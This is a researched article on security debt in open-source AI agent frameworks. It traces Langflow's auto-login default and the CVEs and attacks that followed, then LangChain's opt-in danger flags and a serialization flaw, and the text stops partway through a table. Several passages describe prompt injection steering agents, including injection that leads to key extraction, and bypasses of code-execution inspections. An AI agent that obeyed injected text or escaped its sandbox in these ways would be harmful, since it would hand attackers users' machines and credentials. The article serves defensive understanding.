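# Security debt in open-source AI agent frameworks

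## What security debt is and why agent software accumulates it

Security debt is known or foreseeable security work that a project postpones at release and that takes more effort once people depend on the software. An agent framework lets a language model run tools, such as shell commands, file access or web requests, on a user's behalf. Many of the best-known frameworks are open source, so anyone may read, copy and run the code. Several were widely used before they had a login, a way to contain the commands the model ran, or any check on third-party add-ons. Others had protections but left them off by default. Maintainers then added or tightened these protections (called hardening) while people already relied on the software.

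Five projects show the pattern in different forms. Langflow, a visual builder for agents, logged visitors in automatically until version 1.13. LangChain, a programming library, put its dangerous features behind flags that developers must set. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, gained its authorization rules after release. Companies adopted OpenClaw, a personal assistant designed for a single user. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, opened before anyone vetted the add-ons.

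### What an agent does, and what a flaw in it exposes

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses programmer Simon Willison's definition of a large language model (LLM) agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The request arrives through a gateway, which controls who may talk to the agent. The framework then combines standing instructions, the conversation so far, stored memories, descriptions of the available tools and the request into one text for the model. The model outputs a structured call to a weather service. The framework executes the call, appends the result to the text and passes it back to the model, which outputs a call to create a file. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the framework reaches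 its limit on steps. Users can give the agent new abilities by adding skills, which are sets of instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads.

This loop changes the consequences of a security flaw. In a conventional program, the code determines the behavior, so an attacker who cannot alter the code has to find a mistake in how it handles input. In an agent framework, as Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) point out in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, the model's output is itself an instruction to the machine. Because the framework is designed to run commands for its user, an outsider who gets past a weak or absent login may need no further flaw to run commands too. Engineers call a flaw that lets an outsider run their own code on the machine remote code execution, and it is among the most serious kinds.

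The usual way to limit the damage is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what executed code can reach. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. In 148 of them, commands the model selected could change the host machine. Of those, 137 contained some form of approval or authorization and 103 contained some form of sandboxing. The study recorded whether a mechanism appeared in the code, not whether it worked, so a sandbox that is off by default could count the same as one that is always on.

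To be useful, an OpenClaw agent also needs API keys (the passwords that programs use to call online services), credentials for the user's accounts, and local files. Anyone who controls the agent has the same access, so the damage extends beyond one computer to mail, calendars and paid services. In 155 of the 157 projects that Dai and colleagues reviewed, credentials could be exposed to the agent's tools or to other programs it starts. The agent's memory can prolong the damage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists corruption of stored state among the new risks, since agents keep memories and partial plans from one step to the next.

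The least familiar danger is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text from strangers as if they came from its user. Web pages, emails, tickets and PDF files can all contain such instructions. Requiring a login doesn't prevent this, because the logged-in owner may be the one who asks the agent to read the page. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, the working text that the model reads. The instruction files usually warn the model about injection, but nothing outside the model enforces those warnings, and later text can override them.

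Only 8 of the 157 projects contained tests for prompt injection or similar attacks, while 137 had conventional software tests. Academic research, by contrast, has concentrated on such attacks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) surveyed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% concerned attacks on the model's input, such as prompt injection, and 4.7% concerned the agent's resulting actions, namely tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape.

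### From technical debt to security debt

The debt metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who used it to describe the development of a program for managing cash portfolios. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992). A little debt speeds development if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. If not, every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest. Cunningham still preferred to grow a program in steps. He likened working out the whole program in detail before writing any of it to paying in full and up front.

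*Technical Debt part II* (2008), a post on the personal blog Jarrett House North, applied the idea to Microsoft Windows. According to the post, Microsoft had deferred security decisions until it was adding whole features to make up for weaknesses in earlier ones, and a six-month security push had delayed Vista. In *Security Debt*, Geer and Wysopal (2013) argued that security debt is different because vulnerabilities, unlike bugs triggered by accident, are exploited by an enemy who can call in the debt at the worst moment. The interest Cunningham described is a steady slowing of work that the team can feel. Security debt may have no effect for months, so a team can easily think it has none.

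Researchers have not settled on a definition of security debt. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari, 2025) calls it "not a well-defined concept" and cites a definition from an industry case study by Kruke and colleagues, which covers any design or implementation choice that hinders, or could hinder, a system's security goal. In the lecture *Security Debt in Practice*, Kruke quotes a practitioner who held one hand above the other, the upper for the system as it should be and the lower for the system as it was, and called the space between them the debt.

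Such a gap can open without anyone deciding to leave it. *Security Debt in Practice* (Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood, 2025) treats the debt as security work postponed either willfully, to deliver faster, or unintentionally, through missing knowledge or training. The word "foreseeable" belongs in the definition because debt can be unintentional. Programmers knew long before language models existed that software accepting network connections needs a way to tell its owner from a stranger, so a maintainer who never thought about it has still left the work undone. Agents also have more parts that can accumulate debt. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, memory, tool descriptions and control policies that developers patch together faster than they can validate them, and *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) gives weak access control and unchecked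 tool output as examples.

For the people who have to repay it, the debt takes three forms.

The control, such as a login or vetting process, may be missing, in which case someone has to design and build it. In a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol, the programs on both sides of a connection then have to adopt it.

A security control may also exist but be opt-in. The software then ships with an insecure default, a setting that leaves users unprotected unless they change it, such as Langflow's automatic login. The fix can be as small as changing one value in the code, and nearly all of the disruption falls on people whose setups rely on the old value. Until the default changes, the control protects only users who know to look for it. Pirch and colleagues concluded that running the agents they tested securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. Few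 of the people an easy installer attracts can do this.

The hardest form of security debt is a design that nobody can make safe without breaking features. An assistant that reads any incoming email and may also run any command is both useful and dangerous because it combines the two abilities. Pirch and colleagues judge that established techniques from operating-system security would mitigate many of the vulnerabilities in current agents, but that some capabilities remain "insecure by design." Some developers leave the agent as it is and run it inside a secure environment because they consider retrofitting security into an existing agent difficult and error-prone. This contains the commands, but if the environment also blocks access to the mailbox, the agent no longer works as a mail assistant. The debt metaphor fits this form least well, since more work before release would not have removed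 the problem, and developers could only ship the feature or leave it out.

### Why projects ship first, and why waiting raises the price

Every protection adds a step between downloading a program and seeing it do something. A login means choosing a password, a sandbox may mean installing more software, and an approval rule means interruptions. A framework that requires all of this competes with one that works in a few minutes. Pirch and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's rapid spread to its convenience and easy setup. By May 2026, five months after its first commit (a saved change to the code), it had more than 360,000 GitHub stars, the sixth-highest count on the site. Stars measure interest, not installations, and they don't show how much of that interest came from easy setup rather than from what the agent could do. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing OpenClaw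 with a similar agent that has stricter settings.

Fast development also adds to the debt after launch. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a reported rate of more than 1,000 commits a month and an audit that found an average of three to five new security issues per release over three months. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw passed 200,000 stars within weeks of its January 2026 relaunch, while it still lacked a mature process for handling vulnerability reports.

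Security debt becomes harder to repair as a program gains users. Requiring a login in the first week inconveniences a handful of people, but after a hundred thousand installations the same change breaks scheduled jobs, tutorials, and other programs that expect to connect without a password. Maintainers can spare existing users by applying the stricter setting only to new installations, but older copies then keep their original settings and remain exposed. If maintainers apply it to everyone, some owners will put off the update and miss the other fixes in it. Geer and Wysopal compare such software to a bank that is too big to fail. Once the installed base, meaning the copies already running, is "too big to overwrite," the only option is to add protective software on top, which gives attackers more to target. Their example of full repayment is Microsoft's web server IIS 6.0, which the company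 rebuilt from scratch. The rebuild brought a rising count of reported vulnerabilities back down.

This argument is incomplete because the benefit of a stricter default also grows with the installed base, as there are more people to protect. But users whose setups break complain within hours, while a user whom the new login saved from an intruder never finds out. A maintainer who listens to users will therefore hear mostly reasons to leave the setting alone. People who never open the settings also keep whatever the software shipped with, so a safe default at launch protects them without any effort on their part, and an unsafe one can remain in use after the maintainers decide to change it.

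### When early openness is reasonable

Some of what critics call debt may be a sensible choice. A tool that one person runs on their own computer, and that accepts only local connections, gains little from a login because anyone who can connect can probably already open the owner's files. Approval prompts and sandboxes slow that person down and limit what the tool can do, and an early project may have only a few such users. Dai and colleagues similarly write that the same capability can be acceptable in one setting and risky in another. Cunningham's own argument also favors taking on debt early, while the program is small and easy to rewrite.

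This defense rests on a trust model, a project's statement of whom and what its software assumes to be safe. If that statement is "one trusted owner, on a private machine," the lack of separate user accounts is part of the design, not an oversight. The defense fails if the statement stops being true, which can happen without any change to the code. An owner may move the tool to a rented server to reach it from a phone, or a company may give it to a whole department, as happened with OpenClaw. The defense is also weaker for agents than for older personal software, because an agent that reads the web or incoming mail takes in strangers' text from its first day, even if no stranger can connect to it. Having a single user is a good reason to leave out a login, but not to leave out protections against prompt injection or add-ons by unknown authors.

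### Five questions for every case

Whether a project borrowed sensibly or carelessly depends on dates and settings, and the same five questions apply to each.

1. What was the first default? This is what a new user got without changing anything, which may differ from what the documentation recommended.
2. When did the first opt-in control appear? From that date the maintainers had a remedy in hand, and the remaining delay concerned who received it.
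3. When did the default change? The time between the opt-in control and the new default is the clearest measure of how long a project left a known protection off.
4. What happened to existing installations? An update may switch them over, warn their owners, or leave the old setting in place.
5. What is the evidence of harm? A flaw that a researcher demonstrated, an exposed machine that a scan found, and an attack with a victim are different things.

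The fifth question depends on public records of vulnerabilities. Typically a researcher reports a flaw to the maintainers, who fix it and publish a security advisory, often on GitHub. The flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that CVEs are issued by the CVE program's own team or by other organizations with the authority to do so. Many CVEs carry a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which measures severity and not risk, according to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*. NIST used to add its own score to every CVE, but since April 2026 it no longer does so routinely where the submitter supplied one, because submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA also keeps the KEV catalog, under its directive *BOD 22-01*, which lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. According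 to SecurityWeek, an entry requires a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy. An entry is therefore strong evidence of attacks, but a missing entry proves little, because many advisories have no CVE and cannot qualify, and CISA may never learn of an intrusion on a private person's laptop.

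## Langflow: login off by default until version 1.13

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents on a canvas. The user drags in components, such as a language model, a database or a web search, and connects them into a flow that the server runs. Users can also write their own components in Python. Because running user-supplied code is one of its main features, Langflow's safety depends on who counts as a user. In a default installation before October 2026, anyone who could reach the server counted as one.

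According to the security company Obsidian Security, DataStax bought Langflow in April 2024, and IBM announced in February 2025 that it would buy DataStax. IBM now handles reports of Langflow's vulnerabilities. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, reports that Langflow had 153,000 GitHub stars in 2026. VulnCheck tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use and runs vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys.

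Langflow's documentation tells operators not to expose its ports directly to the internet, and a note in the code describes automatic login as a setting that "should only be used in development environments." But an owner can share a flow through a public page or offer it as a tool to other AI programs, and Reiter and colleagues argue that these features make exposure to the internet more likely. The servers are also worth attacking because they often hold keys to model providers, databases and cloud accounts.

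### A check that ran the code it was checking

Langflow checks a custom component before accepting it. In early versions, this check executed part of the submitted code and did not require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could take it over. A GitHub user described the problem in a public issue on July 27, 2023.

The repair took 19 months. According to Obsidian Security's timeline, another user submitted a fix on November 10, 2024, but the project abandoned it because it would have broken existing features. On February 22, 2025, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai reported a second way to trigger the flaw. On March 3, the maintainers changed the code so that only logged-in users could request the check. Version 1.3.0 included the change. Sunkavally (2025) published Horizon3.ai's findings in *Unsafe at Any Speed* on April 9. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-3248 and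 has a CVSS score of 9.8.

Obsidian Security attributes the delay to a habit common among AI teams, which rush to win users and leave security for later. The abandoned fix suggests a more specific cause. A volunteer had written it by November 2024, but it was dropped because it would have disrupted people who relied on the old behavior. Langflow had financial backing at the time, as DataStax had owned it for seven months.

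The 2025 fix required a login to request the check, but the check still executed code. With automatic login on, the server gave a login to any visitor, so anyone could still request the check. *Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere RCE (CVE-2026-0770)* (Vaghela), from the security company SonicWall, still describes the check as open to outsiders without a login in versions up to 1.7.3. The maintainers were working on a sandbox for the check in November 2025. Langflow now supports sandboxes, but they are optional and cover only its Python interpreter and an older Python tool.

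### New settings in 1.6, the same unsafe default

A second flaw, CVE-2025-34291, came from a combination of loose settings. Browsers normally prevent a page on one website from reading another site's responses unless the other site permits it. Langflow permitted every website, even for requests that carried the user's login. It also let the browser include the cookie that renews a login in requests from other sites. Because logged-in users could run code through the component check, an attacker could take over both the account and the server if a user opened a malicious page. Running Langflow on a private network offered no protection, because the requests came from the user's own browser.

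Obsidian Security reported the flaw on July 29, 2025. The maintainers made a change the same day, but it did not affect the relevant cookie. On September 11 they proposed settings that let operators list the websites they trusted, and added a warning that version 1.7 would stop accepting logins from unlisted sites. Version 1.6.0 added the settings on September 25 but kept the old permissive values as the default. When Obsidian Security asked for an update, DataStax replied on October 3 that "this is with the team." When Obsidian Security published its findings on November 4, the latest version, 1.6.9, was still vulnerable unless the operator had changed the settings. Obsidian Security suspected that the maintainers feared breaking installations whose web page and server run on different domains.

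The maintainers planned two safer defaults for version 1.7, but only one has taken effect. The current edition of Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, for version 1.13, shows that browsers no longer send the renewal cookie with other sites' background requests. Langflow still accepts cross-origin requests from every website by default, including requests that carry the user's login, which the page lists as a security risk in production. The documentation for 1.10 gives the same values.

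For operators who keep the default, the cookie change blocks the attack route that Obsidian Security found. Those who run the web page and the server on unrelated domains have to loosen the cookie setting again, and they recreate the combination behind CVE-2025-34291 unless they also list the websites they trust.

### Automatic login from version 0.5 to 1.12

Langflow added a login in version 0.5, released in 2023. According to Langflow's *Sign Up and Sign In*, automatic login was on by default, so the program behaved as it had before. Unless an operator turned automatic login off to require passwords, every visitor entered the visual editor as a superuser, Langflow's term for an administrator, and other programs could send requests without credentials.

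The project first tried to tighten this in version 1.5. In June 2025 the developer ogabrielluiz (2025) proposed requiring an API key for requests from other programs even when automatic login was on. The first draft rejected every request without a key. During review, the developer added a second setting that waived the requirement and was on by default. A reviewer asked whether this default left the behavior unchanged, and it did. The project merged the change on June 24. According to the security policy, users didn't need to change their workflows in 1.5, but the waiver would disappear in 1.6.

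An early table in the documentation described the waiver backwards, as a setting that would enforce login when turned on. Until Langflow's developers corrected the entry, an operator who followed it to protect a server would have left the server open.

Version 1.6.0, released in September 2025, turned the waiver off by default but did not remove it. Other programs then needed an API key, but the visual editor still logged everyone in as an administrator, who could create API keys there. The new requirement therefore did little to stop anyone who could open the editor. An earlier edition of Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, from the time of version 1.10, said that a future release would turn off automatic login and remove the waiver. Version 1.13 turned off automatic login but kept the waiver, which the current documentation still says will be removed in "a future release."

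On July 2, 2026, IBM classified the effect of the default as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-9103, with a severity score of 9.8. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) reports that in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, any outsider who could reach the server could obtain an administrator token without credentials. Programs send such a token with each request as proof of login, and this one lasted 365 days. IBM added that the permissive cross-origin default could let other websites steal these tokens. Langflow's documentation had always described automatic login as the default, so the behavior IBM scored as critical was largely intended.

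IBM recommended version 1.10.1, which repaired the code around automatic login but left it on by default. This was not enough. On October 28, IBM published four more flaws affecting every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM describing one as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control." Two of the four scored 9.8 for severity and required no account. CVE-2026-93680 let outsiders bypass the login, and CVE-2026-110186 let them run code. IBM did not say whether turning automatic login off protected a server from them.

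Langflow turned login on by default in version 1.13.0 on October 22, 2026, about three years after the login first appeared and 13 months after version 1.6.0. The official Python packages, Docker images (ready-made copies for servers) and source archives now require a password. The developers make this change in a commit that exists only for releases, so a copy built from the development code may still have automatic login on.

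### Operators who turned login on early

Some operators turned automatic login off themselves before version 1.13. For a time this left them with other problems, because the developers had built and tested Langflow mainly with automatic login on.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-34046 Detail* describes one such flaw. In versions before 1.5.1, the code that fetched a flow did not check who owned it when automatic login was off. Any logged-in user could read, change or delete another user's flows and see API keys stored in them as plain text. The developers fixed this in 1.5.1 by limiting every request to the user's own flows, whether or not automatic login is on. The CVE was published on March 27, 2026, at least six months after the fix, and until then companies on older versions had no public identifier for the flaw.

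Another flaw could leave a server exposed even after the operator turned automatic login off. According to Horizon3.ai's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* (H3-2026-0055), versions up to 1.10.1 created an administrator account with a fixed, publicly known password when automatic login was on. Langflow was supposed to delete that account when automatic login was turned off, but failed to if anyone had already used the account, as happens in normal use. An operator who tried Langflow first and secured it later could thus have a login page that still accepted the public password, and had reason to think the problem was solved. Horizon3.ai gave the flaw a score of 9.8.

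In June 2026, a smaller bug affected people who had followed the advice to turn automatic login off. The login page never appeared, and the browser showed a loading symbol indefinitely. Eltortilla1 (2026), in *detect auto-login disabled from FastAPI nested detail field*, traced this to a mismatch between the server's response and the response the web page was written to handle, and proposed a fix for version 1.11. The bug exposed nothing, but the quickest way to get back into the editor was to turn automatic login on again.

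### What upgrading to 1.13 leaves in place

Operators had a strong reason to move to 1.13 at once. It is the only version that fixes the four flaws IBM published in October, and IBM offered no workaround. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0 but lacks the fixes, and the project had released no later 1.12 version by November 2. To get the fixes, operators therefore had to accept other breaking changes, which Langflow's release notes say include the removal of the components for Chroma, a database that many agents use to look up documents.

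Upgrading doesn't turn login on if the operator's settings file explicitly sets Langflow to log visitors in automatically, because that setting overrides the new default. Tutorials and deployment scripts often include the setting, and an operator who copied it years ago may not remember it. The upgrade guide tells operators to delete the line or change its value.

Turning automatic login off also doesn't revoke existing sessions or API keys. Earlier versions issued tokens that lasted a year, so one that an intruder obtained from version 1.10.0 in June 2026 could in principle work until June 2027. Replacing the secret key that signs the tokens should invalidate them, but Langflow checks API keys against its database, so an operator has to review and delete those individually.

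Users who upgrade without preparing may lock themselves out. To remove the danger of the fixed password, Langflow now generates a password for the account behind automatic login, but never shows it to the user, who needs it to log in after the upgrade. Langflow won't start until the operator puts an administrator password in the settings, but this doesn't change the password of an existing account. The user's flows remain in the database, under an account that nobody can log in to.

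The documentation explains how to avoid this. Before upgrading, operators back up the database, configuration folder, secret key and any uploaded files, then set a new password on the existing account while still logged in. They enter the account's name and password in the settings, install the new version with the old database, and check in a fresh browser window that the flows are there. Those who have already upgraded can restore access by temporarily turning on automatic login, with the server closed to everyone else, and setting a password. Deleting the account or reinstalling Langflow can permanently destroy the flows. Creating a second administrator does not help, because the flows remain with the first.

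Langflow's developers have overridden an old setting for webhooks, the addresses through which other services can start a flow. Operators used to be able to exempt webhooks from needing an API key. From version 1.13.2 on, Langflow accepts that exemption in the settings file but ignores it, and rejects webhook requests that have no key. Applying the same rule to automatic login would have closed the remaining open servers as they upgraded, but it would also have locked out more unprepared owners and removed a mode that makes sense on a developer's own computer.

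Several other defaults are still permissive. Any visitor can register an account through Langflow's API, although an administrator must activate it before the person can log in. Users can write their own components unless the operator forbids it, and the built-in tools that execute code are enabled. The developers warn that the settings restricting these features control whether code may run but do not fully isolate users from one another. Other defaults have improved. For example, the current version blocks a flow's web requests to private network addresses by default, which version 1.10 did not.

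### What attackers did with the flaws

VulnCheck keeps a KEV list separate from CISA's. Reiter and colleagues compiled the dates when each list added a Langflow flaw, up to August 11, 2026.

| Flaw | Cause | VulnCheck | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code check open without login | Apr 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Requests allowed from any website | Jan 23, 2026 | May 21, 2026 |
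| CVE-2026-0770 | Server runs untrusted code | Feb 14, 2026 | Jul 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection through public flows | Mar 19, 2026 | Mar 25, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-21445 | Monitoring data open without login | Apr 9, 2026 | not listed |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Uploads can write outside their folder | Jun 8, 2026 | not listed |
| CVE-2026-0769 | Server evaluates input as code | Jun 24, 2026 | not listed |
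| CVE-2026-55255 | Access check that users can bypass | Jun 26, 2026 | Jul 7, 2026 |
| CVE-2024-37014 | Code injection | Aug 1, 2026 | not listed |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection | Aug 4, 2026 | Aug 4, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55450 | Exposure of sensitive information | Aug 9, 2026 | not listed |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Files readable outside their folder | Aug 11, 2026 | not listed |

Only the first flaw on VulnCheck's list had known attacks before 2026. VulnCheck then added eleven more in just over seven months. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on September 1 attackers also began using CVE-2026-0768, which lets outsiders run code without logging in. That brings the 2026 total to at least twelve. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* counts only six other flaws on VulnCheck's list that year, which does not match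 VulnCheck's own table.

As of its October 30 update, CISA's list included six of the twelve Langflow vulnerabilities in the table. CISA added CVE-2025-34291 about four months after VulnCheck did, and CVE-2026-0770 about five months after. An operator who used only CISA's list to decide what to patch would have learned about some attacks late and about others not at all.

The best-documented attacks exploited CVE-2026-33017. Langflow lets strangers run flows that their owner has made public, and the server also executed code that those strangers had inserted. GitHub published the advisory on March 17, 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the security company set up decoy servers within hours and recorded the first attack about 20 hours after publication. No exploit code was public yet, so the attackers must have worked from the advisory or from their own analysis. Over 48 hours,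 Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses, some of which probably belonged to the same operator. The most persistent attacker copied the server's environment settings, which often include database passwords and cloud keys.

Requiring a login would not have prevented this, because the feature is meant for people without accounts. The same is true of some other flaws on the list. CVE-2026-33497 let anyone read files on the server, including the secret key that signs login tokens, and whoever holds that key can forge a login. The security company CrowdSec counted 275 addresses trying to exploit it between August 19 and 31 (*CVE-2026-33497*, 2026). The developers had fixed the flaw in version 1.7.1, but operators whose keys had already leaked also needed to replace them. CVE-2026-9198 is more closely connected to login. The security company Field Effect describes it as a login bypass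 combined with a way to run code, affecting the same range of versions as IBM's bulletin on year-long tokens.

Most attacks came much later than 20 hours after disclosure. CrowdSec's *Langflow Authentication Bypas Moves From Disclosure to Live Exploitations* reports that CVE-2026-21445, which exposed users' conversations and transaction records, was published on January 2, 2026. Exploit code was public two days later, but CrowdSec saw no attacks until April 9, ten days after a popular scanning tool added a template for the flaw. Attackers began targeting CVE-2026-0768 almost eight months after its disclosure in January. A flaw from 2024 was added to VulnCheck's list only in August 2026. Users who updated within a few weeks would have avoided these attacks, though not the one in March.

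Sometimes the fix itself was slow. The security company Tenable reported CVE-2026-5027, the upload flaw, in January 2026. The Stack says the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix it, but names 1.9.0 as the repaired version, which CrowdSec says came out on April 14. On those dates, the delay was closer to three months. VulnCheck recorded that by May 20 an attacker had used the flaw to enter a decoy running version 1.6.9 with automatic login on, eight days after VulnCheck set it up. Over the next two weeks, this attacker installed remote-access software and a program that collected credentials. Another intruder entered a decoy on April 22 through CVE-2025-3248, mined cryptocurrency on it, switched off its security log and began searching for more targets.

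Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attempts on their decoys through three of the flaws. Decoys give good evidence of what attackers want and which flaws they use, but not of how many real servers were compromised. Research by the security company Trend Micro, cited by Obsidian Security, gives some direct evidence of real compromises. It found attackers using CVE-2025-3248 to install the Flodric botnet, a network of hijacked machines, on Langflow servers. A fix has been available since early 2025, but security researchers were still reporting new attacks through the flaw in November 2026, according to posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). In one, an address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign run with AI agents used the flaw to look for keys to AI services.

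## LangChain: dangerous features behind opt-in flags

LangChain is a code library that gives programmers ready-made connections between a language model and documents, databases, web services or other tools. Most people who depend on its defaults use a chatbot or data tool whose developer chose LangChain, and they can't see or change its settings. The developer may keep a default, override it, or never learn that it exists. In Langflow, for example, some components are wrappers around LangChain code, and in one of them Langflow's developers switched on a feature that LangChain leaves off.

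### Moving the risky code to a separate package

Several early LangChain features ran code that a model had written. PALChain answered a question by having the model write a Python program, which LangChain ran inside the application. SQLDatabaseChain had the model write database queries and ran those. By July 2023, researchers had reported vulnerabilities in both, and in `load_prompt`, a function for loading saved prompts that also accepted Python files.

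On July 21, LangChain's founder, Harrison Chase (2023, *remove CVEs*), copied this code into a new experimental section of the project, which became a separate package called `langchain_experimental`. He promised "Zero changes to functionality" in his notes. Developers had until July 28 to adapt their programs, when the old copies were due to be removed from the main package (LangChain, *Migrating*, 2023).

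Three days after that deadline, LangChain (2023) explained the move in a company post titled "Goodbye CVEs, Hello `langchain_experimental`". The project had started out highly experimental, and it included many early features to test what models could do. Code written by a model could cause damage if the model made a simple mistake or an attacker steered it through prompt injection. The company now wanted a dependable main package and a second one for developing new ideas quickly.

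In a GitHub discussion of the plan, LangChain said it also wanted a main package with no known vulnerabilities. The announcement warned of "some short term pains." One user soon asked how the change would affect an application built on the database and table agents. Another could no longer import SQLDatabaseChain from its old location, and the new location did not work either.

The move made developers who didn't need these features safer, because the main package no longer included them. Developers who needed them had to install a package labeled experimental, which ran the same code as before. A company that scanned only the main package for known vulnerabilities would have seen an improvement even if its application was no safer.

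PALChain remained vulnerable after the move. LangChain inspected programs before running them to block dangerous ones, but researchers kept finding ways around the inspection. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-194* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, records a bypass of an earlier fix in October 2023. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026) covers CVE-2024-27444, a bypass of the next fix that worked because the inspection did not prohibit several of Python's built-in attributes. LangChain had already warned developers in *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains* (2023) that these checks "will not deter sophisticated attackers" and could not replace a sandbox.

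On October 27, 2023, the maintainers extended the approach to the tools that run Python and the agents that use them, including those that answer questions about tables. LangChain's *Deprecate PythonRepl tools and Pandas/Xorbits/Spark DataFrame/Python/CSV agents* deprecated the versions in the main package and directed developers to the experimental one, because the code is safe only "with appropriate sandboxing." Eugene Yurtsev (eyurtsev, 2023) later added the vulnerability identifier CVE-2023-39659 to the title of the change.

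### Flags that the developer must set

LangChain next made its code stop unless a developer had explicitly accepted the risk, starting with file loading. Some of its functions used pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file can run code when a program loads it. In early 2024, the maintainers added a parameter called `allow_dangerous_deserialization`. According to LangChain's *Allow passing `allow_dangerous_deserialization` when loading LLM chain*, the parameter was meant to prevent unsafe loading without the user's notice. It also broke working programs. Some models, such as those from the data company Databricks, now needed the parameter, but the function that loaded them as part of a saved chain ignored it. Developers could not opt in until the maintainers fixed that function.

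In June 2024, Yurtsev's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* added a similar parameter, `allow_dangerous_code`, to PALChain and to three agents that work with tables. It is false by default, and the program stops with an error unless the developer sets it to true. For about eleven months before this change, since PALChain's move to the experimental package, developers could run it without confirming anything.

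The reference page for one of these agents, LangChain's *create_pandas_dataframe_agent*, describes the risk the developer accepts as arbitrary code execution and data loss. It advises against using the agent on untrusted input, with elevated permissions, or without consulting a security team. Requiring the flag is a clear improvement on a note elsewhere in the documentation, because nobody can run the agent without at least seeing the error. Reviewers can also search an application's code for the flag to find where the developer accepted the risk.

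But a hurried developer can accept in a few seconds without ever reading the notice. The example program on the same page leaves the parameter out, so a developer who copies it first gets the error, and the error message includes the exact setting that clears it.

When `allow_dangerous_code` is true, the agent's code has the same access to the machine as it had before the parameter existed. A developer who wants isolation has to arrange it separately. LangChain has announced a sandbox that runs Python with configurable permissions, but the parameter doesn't check whether the developer uses this sandbox or any other.

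The flags also cover only the functions that someone has added them to. GitLab's *CVE-2024-5998* (September 2024) describes unsafe pickle loading in LangChain versions before 0.2.4, in a function for FAISS, a tool for searching document collections. The basic tool for running Python has no such flag in the current documentation. In the example in LangChain's *Python REPL integration*, the tool runs the code on the host machine and prints a warning.

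Sometimes developers can remove the danger instead of putting it behind a flag. In a *Proposal* on LangChain's forum, a user offered to add saving and loading to the project's connection for USearch, another search tool, and to store the documents in a plain-text format that can't run code, so developers would have no flag to set. This works for file formats, where a safe alternative exists, but not for an agent whose purpose is to run Python.

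### User data that LangChain treated as its own

The most serious recent flaw in LangChain's core package was in a feature that nobody had labeled dangerous. Applications often save data as text and rebuild it later, for example to store a conversation. When LangChain saves one of its own objects this way, it adds a reserved marker so that it can recognize the object on loading. The functions that saved data did not check whether user data contained the same marker. If it did, LangChain rebuilt that data as one of its own trusted objects. GitHub's advisory for the flaw, *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), appeared on December 23, 2025. OSV's entry, *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3.

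By default, when LangChain rebuilt an object that referred to a secret, it looked the secret up in the environment, the set of values an operating system passes to a program, where developers usually keep API keys. The flaw's worst consequence was that an attacker who controlled the saved data could use this default to extract the keys. The attacker could also make LangChain create objects with settings of the attacker's choice, and some objects contact the network or access files as soon as they are created. An older check limited this to classes in LangChain's own packages, so the attacker could not load arbitrary Python code.

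Applications could be vulnerable even if their developers never called the faulty functions directly. According to GitHub, LangChain used them internally for some kinds of streaming and for message history. In the most common attack path, prompt injection could influence certain fields in the model's response, which the application then saved and reloaded. Data was therefore not necessarily safe to load just because the application itself had saved it.

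The fix in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 made the saving functions mark such user data as ordinary data. It also changed three loading defaults to limit the damage from similar mistakes.

| Setting | Old default | New default |
|---|---|---|
| `secrets_from_env`: read secrets from the environment | On | Off |
| `allowed_objects`: classes that LangChain may rebuild | Any suitable class in its trusted packages | A shorter approved list |
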